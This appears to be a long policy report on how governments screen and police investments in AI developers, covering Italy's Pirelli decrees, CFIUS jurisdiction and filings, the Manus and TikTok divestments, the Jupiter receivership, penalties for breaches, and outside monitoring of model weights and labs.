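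The US government's golden share in US Steel is perpetual, while Sinochem can end the Italian restrictions itself and knows exactly how many shares it has to sell to do so. Fonte and Piovaccari read the threshold as a sign that Rome wanted a smaller Chinese stake. If so, this was a gentler method than the British order that forced Nexperia to sell Newport Wafer Fab, because Sinochem could choose when to sell and, within limits, to whom. But it still had good reason to sell, since it owned a third of a company in which it had three board seats and no influence.

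This combination of strict limits and a clear exit would be worth copying for an AI developer with an unwelcome shareholder, but the design assumes that the problem is one particular investor.

### Eight years, and filings by the shareholders

The first decree came eight years after the Chinese purchase. fDi Intelligence found only one other public example of a European government intervening on security grounds long after an investment, at Newport, after 16 months. At Pirelli the delay may have done little harm. Tronchetti Provera told reporters in September 2026 that the Chinese shareholder had never taken part in management, according to Radiocor. He has an interest in saying so, but the closed investigation of 2024–25 also suggests this. At an AI developer, an eight-year delay would span several generations of models.

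His remark also raises a problem for the government. If Sinochem never took part in management, the decrees either stopped it when it was about to or addressed a problem that hardly existed. The renewed pact supports the first explanation for the 2023 decree, because it would have let a board with a Chinese majority choose the chief executive. The case for the 2026 decree is less obvious, since the earlier limits seem to have been working. The government argued that the end of the pact removed part of the protection and made additional measures necessary. Culmone (2026), in *Il caso Pirelli tra golden power, governance societaria e tecnologie critiche*, also reads the second decree as a continuation of the first, given that the pact had lapsed.

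Both reviews began with filings by shareholders. In 2023 CNRC brought the pact to the government almost ten months after signing it. The government had an opportunity to intervene because the two owners needed a contract and the law made them renew it every three years. If Sinochem had held 60 percent and needed no pact, there might have been nothing to file in 2023 and no decree. An AI developer with one dominant owner would be in that position. If a developer has several large investors, their agreements on board seats are likely to be the best opportunity to intervene under a law like Italy's, so it would help officials to know when those agreements expire.

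### Who gained

Camfin gained most from the two decrees. In 2023 it held 14 percent of the shares and obtained the right to name the chief executive. By 2026 it held 26 percent, and its list won 12 of the 15 board seats. Both Camfin and Pirelli had publicly called for curbs on Sinochem. Camfin's refusal to renew the pact set off the second review, so a private shareholder chose when the state would act against its rival.

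Andrea Marinoni, a partner at the consultancy Kearney, said the government had used the argument about sensitive tyre data in its 2023 decree to change Pirelli's governance in favour of the Italian side. Critics made a similar complaint about the UniCredit case, that industrial policy was being presented as security. The Pirelli conditions are more closely linked to a security concern, since most of them deal with data, know-how and instructions from a foreign state company. Still, a government that wanted only to protect the technology could have kept the information barrier without limiting board seats. US policy explains the limit on seats.

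### The part played by US rules

Reuters reported that Italy introduced the 2026 restrictions to try to avoid US limits on companies under Chinese control. Pirelli was under time pressure because carmakers were choosing suppliers for their 2027 models, which would need authorisation before entering the US market, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Pirelli, the market points to a change in governance* (2026). The 2023 information barrier would not help much if American officials looked at who owned Pirelli and who sat on its board.

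It is hard to say how much of Sinochem's retreat the decree caused. The strongest evidence that it had an effect is the share price Sinochem accepted, because a stake with so few rights was no longer worth a premium. Sinochem had wanted a premium while it had a majority on the board. Five weeks after losing that majority, it sold 14 percent of the company at €6.50 a share, on a day when the stock closed at €6.51, and in November it accepted a discount.

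But the American rules reduced the value of the same stake, because they threatened Pirelli's sales for as long as a Chinese state company was its main owner. They needed no trigger event, such as a share purchase in Milan, because they apply to products sold in the United States. In January 2026, three months before the Italian cabinet set its threshold at 9.99 percent, Bloomberg's *Pirelli, Sinochem Mull Lowering of Stake in Tiremaker to 10%* (2026) reported that the two companies were already discussing a cut to about 10 percent, which would have made Sinochem a passive investor.

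## CFIUS: what the US can review and what it cannot

CFIUS can review only transactions that involve a foreign person, so it can review a foreign investor's 4 percent stake in an American AI company but not an American's purchase of the whole company. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The committee can clear a deal or set conditions on it, but only the president can prohibit one.

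One example is a state-owned Gulf fund that wants to buy shares in a Californian developer of frontier models.

### Who counts as a foreign person

US Treasury's *Final FIRRMA Regulations Part 800 Unofficial* defines a foreign person as a foreign national, government or entity, or any company that one of these controls or could control. The Gulf fund is a foreign person, but an American developer with many foreign shareholders usually isn't. In one example in the rules, unrelated foreign investors hold 45 percent of the equity in a company organised abroad, and US nationals hold the rest. The company isn't a foreign person as long as none of the foreign investors controls it. If one of them gained control, the company would become a foreign person, and CFIUS could review its purchases of American businesses.

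CFIUS decides who is foreign by citizenship, not residence, so a founder who has lived in San Francisco for 20 years on a green card is still a foreign national. But it couldn't review the founding of that person's company, because starting a new business is not the acquisition of an existing one.

### What counts as control

Control means the power to decide important matters for a company, even if the holder never uses it. Under *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, that power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract or "a special share". A foreign government whose only stake in an American developer is a golden share could therefore control it in the legal sense.

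The important matters on the regulation's list include:

- selling or leasing the main assets, including intangible ones
- closing or moving research facilities
- the rules for handling secret technical information
- appointing or dismissing senior managers
- appointing or dismissing employees with access to critical technology

An official drafting a golden share for an AI developer could borrow from this list, which covers secrets and staff, unlike the reported vetoes over US Steel.

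The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. The examples below come from the rule on control and neighbouring sections, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*.

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Observer at board meetings of a company that makes critical technology | No control, but CFIUS can review it |
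| 7% | None; bought on the open market as a passive investment | Outside CFIUS's reach |
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No control |
| 20% | Has irrevocably agreed to stay passive; keeps two standard protections | No control |
| 50% | Has agreed not to vote for 10 years | Control |

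The standard protections for minority investors include vetoes over selling all the company's assets, filing for voluntary bankruptcy and signing contracts with the majority owner. These protections don't amount to control by themselves.

### When CFIUS can review a stake without control

CFIUS can review a smaller stake only if the company makes critical technology, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data. The investor must also receive at least one of three rights, which FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* sets out:

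- access to material technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a right to nominate a director, or observer status
- involvement, beyond voting its shares, in important decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure

There is no minimum shareholding. Involvement includes advising the person who decides, so a right to be consulted is enough. Investors from a few favoured countries are exempt from this part of the rules, but CFIUS can still review their investments if they gain control.

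A frontier developer would probably qualify because of its data. The rules cover health information about more than a million identifiable people, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is bound to collect that. Its technology is a less certain basis, because the legal definition of "critical technology" relies largely on export-control lists. A model counts only if those lists, which change over time, cover it.

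The distinction affects what an investor can learn. A board seat would bring the Gulf fund within CFIUS's reach whichever basis applied. But the rules leave a serious gap because they define protected technical information in terms of critical technology or infrastructure. If the developer qualified only because of its users' data, the fund could receive regular briefings on training methods without triggering a review, as long as it had no board rights and no say in how the company handled the data.

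### Which filings are mandatory

Most filings are voluntary. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one in two main situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes.

The first requirement applies when an investor acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a company with critical technology, infrastructure or data, and a single foreign state holds 49 percent or more of the investor. When the state holds its stake through a parent company, a small difference in ownership can decide whether the requirement applies. If a state owns 75 percent of a parent that owns 51 percent of the investor, the rules treat the parent's holding as 100 percent, so the state's share is 75 percent. If the parent owns only 49 percent, the state's share is 49 percent of 75 percent, or 36.75 percent, and the requirement doesn't apply.

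The second situation concerns companies that make a critical technology whose export to the investor would need a US licence. Here a small stake is enough if it brings control or one of the three rights.

A Gulf fund buying 3 percent of the developer would fall below the first threshold for mandatory filing. Whether it met the second would depend on the export lists and the fund's rights in the developer. The fund might still file voluntarily, because a cleared deal is normally safe from later review unless the parties misled CFIUS or seriously breached an agreement with it. If the parties don't file, CFIUS can open a review even after the deal closes.

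### From filing to the president's desk

The fund can submit either a full notice or a short declaration, which CFIUS must assess within 30 days. After a declaration, the committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion.

Filing a notice with CFIUS starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need more time, they can open an investigation of up to 45 days, which they can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless officials find that it will not harm national security. If they find a risk that no condition can adequately reduce, they may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The president can prohibit the purchase or order the investor to sell.

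Without the extension, this adds up to 105 days. The British limit is 105 working days, so the American limit is about six weeks shorter. The parties often withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the clock and gives them more time to negotiate. Government shutdowns pause the clock, and those of late 2025 and early 2026 paused it for more than 120 days in total, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025.

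### What a national security agreement can contain

CFIUS can impose conditions, but it usually negotiates an agreement with the parties. Since late 2024 it has been able to require them to answer its proposed terms within three business days, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The terms can bind both the investor and the American company because both are parties to the deal.

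Several of the terms that CFIUS listed for 2025 would suit an AI developer. They can limit transfers of intellectual property, separate computer networks, keep certain facilities in the US and restrict who may enter them. They can also require a government-approved director or security officer, and government approval before the investor gains more shares or rights. Some agreements require the company to notify the government before changing where it stores data, and to wait until the government has no objection. A similar clause covering model weights would let the government object before the company moved a copy.

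But, as under the British Act, conditions may address only risks that arise from the transaction. CFIUS could block the Gulf fund's access to secret research, but it would have little basis for delaying the developer's next model. The developer can also always turn down the fund's money.

### The figures for 2025

CFIUS assessed 347 filings in 2025 (140 declarations and 207 notices). The table counts notices by the year they were filed.

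| Year | Declarations | Notices | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 164 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 154 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 109 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 116 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 140 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

Presidents made only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices of the past decade, but the committee stops or changes many more deals. In 2025 it cleared 15 notices after the parties accepted an agreement. Parties withdrew 61 notices and filed 51 of them again, mostly to get more time to consider CFIUS's terms. They abandoned seven deals because CFIUS saw no workable remedy or because they rejected the one it offered, and three more for commercial reasons. At the end of the year the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions.

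Not counting government shutdown days, CFIUS cleared 67 percent of transactions in the 30-day assessment or the first 45-day review. It also looks for deals that nobody filed. Officials found thousands of possible cases in 2025, examined 90 closely, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

The report has no separate category for AI, but it does show that Gulf investors file often. In 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates submitted 18 notices and six declarations, and Saudi investors submitted four notices and three declarations. Chinese investors submitted the most notices, 33, but Japan, the Emirates and Canada led when repeated filings were counted only once.

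### Rain: a Saudi-backed fund has to sell

Rain is a Californian start-up that designs AI chips, and Sam Altman was an early investor. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain in 2022. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had forced the fund to sell its shares.

CFIUS has to keep its cases confidential, so the public doesn't know which of the fund's rights caused concern or whether officials considered milder conditions. Like Nexperia at Newport Wafer Fab, the fund was already a shareholder when it had to sell.

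### Cerebras: the shares change, the customer stays

The case of Cerebras, another Californian maker of AI chips, ended differently. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and the two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, according to NBC Miami. According to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025), they argued that CFIUS had no authority to review such shares.

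The switch to non-voting shares did not end the matter quickly. The companies asked to withdraw in September 2024, and Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). An investor without votes is less likely to have control, but CFIUS could still have reviewed the stake if it came with a board observer or access to technical secrets.

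The CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. In December 2025, as the company prepared to try again, Reuters reported that G42 no longer appeared among Cerebras's investors, but it could not learn why. CFIUS had cleared the relationship nine months earlier, so it would be wrong to say that the committee forced G42 out.

G42 remained Cerebras's biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). Emirati organisations supplied 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, according to *Cerebras* (2026) on UAE Perspectives, a site that promotes business with the UAE. A customer that large can probably influence which products a chip company develops, even if it owns no shares. Yet in one example in the CFIUS rules, a foreign buyer takes a manufacturer's entire annual output under a long-term contract, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the contract.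 The review therefore covered G42's shareholding but not its purchases, which were the larger source of influence.

### MGX and the passive stake

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024 with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The rights attached to these stakes are mostly not public, so outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS reviewed the investments or had the power to.

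An investor in this position can stay outside the rules by giving up rights:

1. It keeps its voting stake at 10 percent or less and holds it purely as an investment. A larger stake can also escape, but the investor then loses the specific exemption for small passive holdings and has to show that it lacks control in some other way.
2. It takes no board seat, no observer and no right to nominate a director.
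3. It accepts financial reports but no technical secrets. A developer may even announce that it has finished a prototype, so long as it leaves out the technical details.
4. It votes its shares like anyone else, or holds non-voting shares, and has no right to be consulted about technology or data.

A foreign investor can invest through a fund that Americans manage. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets the investor sit on the fund's advisory board under certain conditions without bringing the investment under review. The exemption ends if the investor gains access to the target company's technical secrets.

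CFIUS considers whether a foreign investor is buying repeatedly into one sector, which would describe MGX's stakes in three rival developers. But it can consider that pattern only when at least one of the purchases falls within its jurisdiction, and three passive stakes would all fall outside it.

### The fast track for known investors

The Trump administration wants more investment from allied countries and less from China. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a faster route for trusted investors, and in May the Treasury announced a Known Investor Program. The program is meant to collect information about frequent investors before they file, so that officials can spend less time on the buyer and more on the deal. According to CFIUS, a pilot group of frequent filers has been answering a questionnaire longer than the one in the regulations.

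In February 2026 the Treasury asked for public comments on its Known Investor Program and published the proposed criteria for the first time. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the criteria are not formally limited to particular countries. They cover an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries, so an Emirati fund could qualify if it could show that it lacks close ties to China. The programme is due to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026).

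Joining the programme will not change CFIUS's jurisdiction or its legal deadlines, and the Treasury's notice in the Federal Register (2026) states that joining does not guarantee any particular outcome. The programme would matter little to a fund with passive stakes, which has nothing to file. It would help investors who want a board seat or a closer partnership, whose cases most need careful review.

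### Does allied money strengthen American laboratories?

Supporters of Gulf investment argue that frontier AI developers need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and that foreign shareholders without special rights can provide some of that money without gaining a formal say. Their best example is Cerebras, which thanked the Emirati leadership for supporting American AI companies. In May 2026, when G42 was no longer listed as an investor, Cerebras sought to raise up to $3.5 billion on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026). Investment also gives Washington bargaining power over the investor. AGBI reports that G42 had to cut its close ties with the Chinese company Huawei to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft cleared.

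Critics fear that Gulf companies could give China access to American technology, the concern Reuters reported in the Cerebras case. They also worry about influence outside any contract. In July 2025 Wired published parts of a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He expected the implicit promise of investment in later rounds to give the investors some soft power. He proposed to take only purely financial investment and hold firm if they asked for more.

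Amodei's worry is hard to test, because a company that avoids offending an investor leaves no record of it. There is no public evidence that MGX has changed a decision at any of the three developers. But CFIUS's rules are poorly suited to the problem, because they are based on an investor's rights, and an investor's influence may come only from the prospect of further investment. Limiting how much a developer raises from one country would address this more directly, but CFIUS can't impose such a limit on passive stakes it has no power to review.

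### American buyers, founders and boards

None of these powers apply when the parties are American. CFIUS could not review a US technology company's outright purchase of the Californian developer, whereas the British Act covers domestic buyers too. CFIUS also could not intervene if the founders dismissed the chief executive, rewrote the charter, refused a defence contract or published the model weights, because there would be no foreign person and no transaction.

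CFIUS also cannot review some transactions with foreigners. Its powers do not cover a licence to use technology or the purchase of software alone, so a foreign company could license a copy of the model weights without a CFIUS review. Export controls, which are a separate power, might prevent this. A foreign rival that acquired the technology together with the staff, customers and brand would be buying a business, and CFIUS could review that. A licence combined with job offers to the leading researchers would fall somewhere between these two cases. An ordinary loan is also exempt until a default seems likely to give the lender control or special rights.

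A president who wanted more influence over an American-owned developer could look for a foreign shareholder whose stake CFIUS had not reviewed and start a review, much as Washington used a Japanese takeover to obtain its golden share in US Steel. This would work only if the stake carried control or one of the three rights. The developer could also buy out the shareholder, which would leave CFIUS with no transaction on which to base new demands.

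## Making an order stick: Manus, TikTok and the monitoring of conditions

Meta's purchase of Manus is the clearest public case of a government undoing an AI deal after it had closed. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human help. Its founders started it in China, moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and announced on 29 December 2025 that the company was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's screening office ordered the parties to reverse the deal.

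### China's claim to a company in Singapore

Formally, China had little left to screen, because the buyer, Meta, was American and the company that operated Manus was Singaporean. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

The office, which belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued a single sentence. It gave no reasons and named no company, and it prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project". The law firm note O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) takes that word as a sign that officials were looking past the legal entities to the Chinese business behind them. A Chinese disputes lawyer, in an article for the legal publisher Chambers, reconstructs the argument that officials probably relied on:

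1. A Beijing company founded in 2022 did the early engineering, and Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of it in early 2025. This ties the project to Chinese territory.
2. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in the country made "directly or indirectly", so buying an offshore company can count.
3. The screening rules of 2021 apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in key technologies or important internet services.
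4. The product, technology and team stayed largely the same after the move, so officials could treat the restructuring and the sale as one continuous matter.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm this, and the article acknowledges that the decision discloses no complete test. The fourth step is the most open to attack, because a company's original know-how always comes from the place where it started. On that reasoning, it is hard to see when a company would have finished leaving China. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, defends the approach as a preference for substance over form, with regulators considering whether the technology, data and key people still have a real connection to the country. Neither lawyer can say how much connection is enough. The British test, which depends on whether a company has activities or customers in the UK, is clearer.

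The choice of law also mattered. Chinese officials had publicly considered export controls and data transfer rules, but O'Melveny points out that neither would have let them undo a change of ownership. Merger control would have been slow and required officials to publish their reasons. The screening law didn't require that, and its decisions can't be appealed.

### Whether the deal was undone

The formal sanctions for defying the office look mild for a company of Meta's size, though Zhou mentions further regulatory consequences, including marks against a company's credit record. China had stronger means of pressure. In March officials had summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials then told them that they could not leave the country, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta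 Acquisition* (2026). According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)). Meta also had business to lose, since advertisers in China supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) reported that Meta did not contest the order. Which of these pressures mattered most can only be inferred.

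The separation took about four months:

- **From early June**, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems. A memo seen by Bloomberg told Meta employees to move their Manus projects to Meta's own systems and start no new ones, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.
- **On 11 August**, Manus announced its return to independence. It would delete the data that certain users had generated since the day of the acquisition, and those users could download their work beforehand and restore it afterwards, as Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) explained.
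- **By early September**, the original founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).
- **On 8 October**, its parent announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent and two other existing investors taking part (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)).

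Meta's purchase of Manus was unwound much faster than Nexperia's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab. But China's rules call for restoring the situation that existed before the investment, which did not quite happen. Benchmark, an American fund that led a $75 million round in 2025 and took a board seat, isn't among the investors named in October. Manus was also reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China ahead of a Hong Kong listing. The terms on which Meta gave up its ownership are not public.

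Less is known about what Meta had already absorbed. It had planned to move about 100 Manus employees into its AI organisation, and had given some of them access to its offices and corporate accounts in Singapore. Meta had also built Manus's agent technology into products including Instagram, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The firewall stopped further exchange, but there appears to be no public information on whether any engineers stayed at Meta or whether Meta deleted the code it had taken over. Meta's engineers also had about five months to learn how Manus worked, and no order could remove that knowledge. China's rules provide for supervision of an unwinding, but the published decision set out no procedure for it.

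The case also provides little evidence about model weights. Manus became known for its agent software, and observers never settled how far it depended on other companies' models, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). If Meta had bought a frontier developer, returning the shares would not have shown that Meta had destroyed its copies of the weights.

### TikTok: five years from order to divestment

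The United States had a harder time with a company whose owner was in China. ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest TikTok's US business within 90 days. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and CFIUS extended the deadline several times. The Biden administration then put the litigation on hold while it negotiated.

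ByteDance offered to accept conditions instead of a sale. Oracle, an American company, would store American users' data in its cloud and inspect the source code. US officials decided they could not police such an agreement. They told a federal court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years, during which ByteDance would keep changing the code. A frontier developer would be similarly hard to monitor, since its software changes daily and nobody can tell what has been done to a model by reading its weights.

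Unlike the 2020 order, a statute Congress passed in April 2024 prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok if ByteDance did not sell it. With penalties of up to $5,000 for each of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. American courts could easily enforce the penalties against Apple, Google and Oracle, which had no reason to run that risk for ByteDance. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025.

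After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026, five years and five months after the first order, investors set up a majority-American-owned joint venture for the US business, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to Chambers. The statute was strong enough to make ByteDance sell, but Trump delayed enforcing it for a year because he preferred to negotiate.

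Weeks after the 2020 order, China put recommendation algorithms like TikTok's under export control, so ByteDance also needed Beijing's permission to sell the most valuable part of the business. Manus's founders, by contrast, were Chinese citizens with ties to the country, and the US government did not take a comparable position on Meta's behalf. An order is much easier to carry out when the people and assets it covers are within the issuing government's reach and no other government obstructs it.

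### Suirui and Jupiter: the first lawsuit

The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the first time the US government asked a court to enforce a presidential divestment order, in February 2026. The case concerns Jupiter Systems, which makes hardware and software, used by the US military, for arranging many video feeds on large displays. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing only in 2024, and on 8 July 2025 Trump prohibited the purchase and gave Suirui 120 days to sell.

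The order covered access as well as ownership. It immediately barred Suirui's personnel from Jupiter's non-public source code, technical information, computer systems and US facilities (Paul, Weiss, 2026). It also let CFIUS object to any proposed buyer within 30 days. CFIUS extended the sale deadline twice. When Suirui still hadn't sold, the Justice Department sued on 9 February 2026 and asked the court to appoint a receiver to manage Jupiter.

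Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and that a receivership would damage the business. It argued that CFIUS had breached due process by showing it only a summary of the unclassified evidence, and that the government could not show urgent harm from a purchase that had closed years earlier without any known incident. The last argument has some force, because the government left Suirui in control for five years before acting.

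The court granted the request on 26 May. It rejected the government's claim that a company can't raise constitutional defences in an enforcement suit, but found that CFIUS had disclosed enough. Both sides accepted that judges could not review the president's findings on national security. The court held that Suirui's continued control posed an imminent risk, and that nothing short of a receiver would deal with it during the case.

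The ruling is useful to the government in later cases because it shows that a court will take control of a company from its owner before the final judgment, and because it spares the government from proving the security risk again. But more than ten months passed between the order and the receiver's appointment, and during that time the bar on access to source code depended largely on Suirui's obedience. The lawsuit was still open at the end of May.

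Courts also have limited power outside their own country. Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker that had to sell Newport Wafer Fab, is now the subject of a dispute in its home country. In November 2026 a company-law court in Amsterdam imposed restrictions on Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, including a duty to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Officials appointed by the Dutch court are meanwhile sounding out investors who might take a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). An AI developer with a second laboratory abroad could split in the same way, and each half might have its own copy of the weights.

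### Who checks that a company keeps its promises

Most screening decisions that impose anything impose conditions, so the usual enforcement problem is years of supervision. CFIUS assigns each agreement to one or more lead agencies, often the departments of Defense, Justice or Homeland Security. They use several methods, and a strict agreement combines them:

- **Reports.** The company sends regular statements of compliance and must report breaches and security incidents within a set time.
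- **A security officer or security director.** The officer is an employee who runs the protective measures. The director sits on the board. The government usually has to approve both, and both have a duty to report to it.
- **An outside monitor.** The company pays a firm that the government has approved, and the firm watches compliance continuously and reports to the government.
- **An outside auditor.** A separate firm tests the controls at intervals, for example by checking who had access to a restricted system.
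- **Site visits.** Officials inspect the premises, interview staff and compare what they find with the reports.

In Britain the Cabinet Office supervises orders, and the Act lets ministers demand documents and summon witnesses. An order can add reporting duties, audits or a body such as Vodafone's national security committee. In Italy the decree usually assigns monitoring to a ministry, which reviews the company's reports and can open a formal proceeding. The proceeding on Sinochem's conduct at Pirelli lasted 11 months, and officials found no breach.

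All three governments learn most of what they know from the companies they supervise. The obvious remedy is a security director, but a controlling shareholder may be able to remove the director. In a case CFIUS disclosed in 2024, a company's majority shareholders dismissed all its independent directors, which left the security director post vacant and the security committee unable to function. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million. Drafters can make this harder by requiring the government's consent to remove a security director and by barring access to sensitive systems while the post is vacant.

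### What a breach costs

The three laws set high maximum fines but calculate them differently.

| Country | Maximum fine for breaching conditions | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The greatest of $5 million per violation, the value of the deal, or the value of the party's stake | Court orders; a reopened review after a serious intentional breach |
| United Kingdom | The higher of £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, with daily fines for a continuing breach | Up to five years in prison for individuals; court orders |
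| Italy | Twice the value of the deal, with a minimum of 1 percent of the companies' turnover | Loss of voting rights; void resolutions; an order to restore the earlier situation |

Suppose a cloud company with an annual turnover of £100 billion buys 30 percent of an AI developer for £3 billion and then breaks a condition. The maximum penalty would be £5 billion in Britain and £6 billion in Italy. In the United States it would be £3 billion, or the stake's value at the time of the breach if that were higher. An AI developer's shares can multiply in price within a year, so the American maximum may become the highest of the three.

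Actual penalties have been far lower. In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile US $60 million, by far its largest penalty at the time. T-Mobile, whose main shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, had accepted a national security agreement in 2018 to merge with its rival Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data, and it reported some of the incidents late, which delayed the government's response. The fine was less than a thousandth of T-Mobile's annual revenue. Also in 2024, CFIUS fined another company $1.25 million for false statements in its filing, including forged documents. The British government reported no fines or prosecutions in the early years of its Act.

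Low fines may mean that companies mostly comply or that officials rarely detect breaches, and the published figures don't show which. Fines of this size would hardly deter a company that stood to gain a frontier model. The threat of losing the whole investment is probably a stronger deterrent, and the Jupiter case has made it more believable.

### Breach of a golden share

A golden share has no system of fines behind it. If the company acts without consent, the state's remedies come from company law and any contract that accompanies the share. The state can ask a court to declare the act void, block it, or order the company to reverse it. It may also sue directors who knowingly ignored the charter. In Delaware, where US Steel is incorporated, the court that hears company disputes can issue a temporary order within days.

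In such a case, the state has to prove only that the act was on the list and that nobody consented to it, not that it threatened national security. If the list is clear, that is a simpler question than the one in the Jupiter dispute. But the company can argue before an ordinary judge that its act falls outside the list, and the judge owes the government no special deference on what a charter means.

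Annulling an unauthorised licence for model weights would leave the licensee with its copy, so a contract can set the consequences of a breach in advance. The developer might agree to pay a fixed sum for each unauthorised transfer. Alternatively, the state might receive an option to buy the company, like the one Australia holds over Austal's defence subsidiary, and could exercise it after a serious breach. In the case of US Steel, Washington can also impose fines under the screening law.

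Neither set of remedies helps if the government never learns of the breach. People outside the company would know within hours that a furnace had closed, but they would see no trace of a model being copied.

### What a monitor would have to watch in an AI company

A one-terabyte file takes less than a quarter of an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Quarterly reports and site visits with a week's notice are too slow to stop such a copy. Monitoring of model weights therefore has to rely on technical limits that prevent large transfers and on records that the company's own staff cannot alter.

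| Matter to watch | Evidence that a monitor would need |
|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A register of every storage location; alerts on large outgoing transfers; approval by two people for each new copy |
| An investor's access to secrets | Account lists and access logs; records of technical briefings and visits |
| Training in another country | Contracts for data centres; records of large computing jobs |
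| Loss of know-how | Departures of senior researchers, together with any licence to their new employer |
| Release of a model | The release schedule and safety test results, before the decision |

Some of this is routine, because a developer that protects its weights properly already keeps such logs. It is harder to find people who understand the records and can tell when something is missing. Governments have few such people, and a visiting official with only a checklist would depend on the engineers he was supposed to check.

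Two arrangements from late 2026 show how outsiders might monitor a frontier AI developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named four groups, including METR, that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

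Some evidence suggests that such access changes what outsiders conclude. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models drew on examples that the public version left out. These led METR to think that Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also said it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so even reviewers with this access can miss things.

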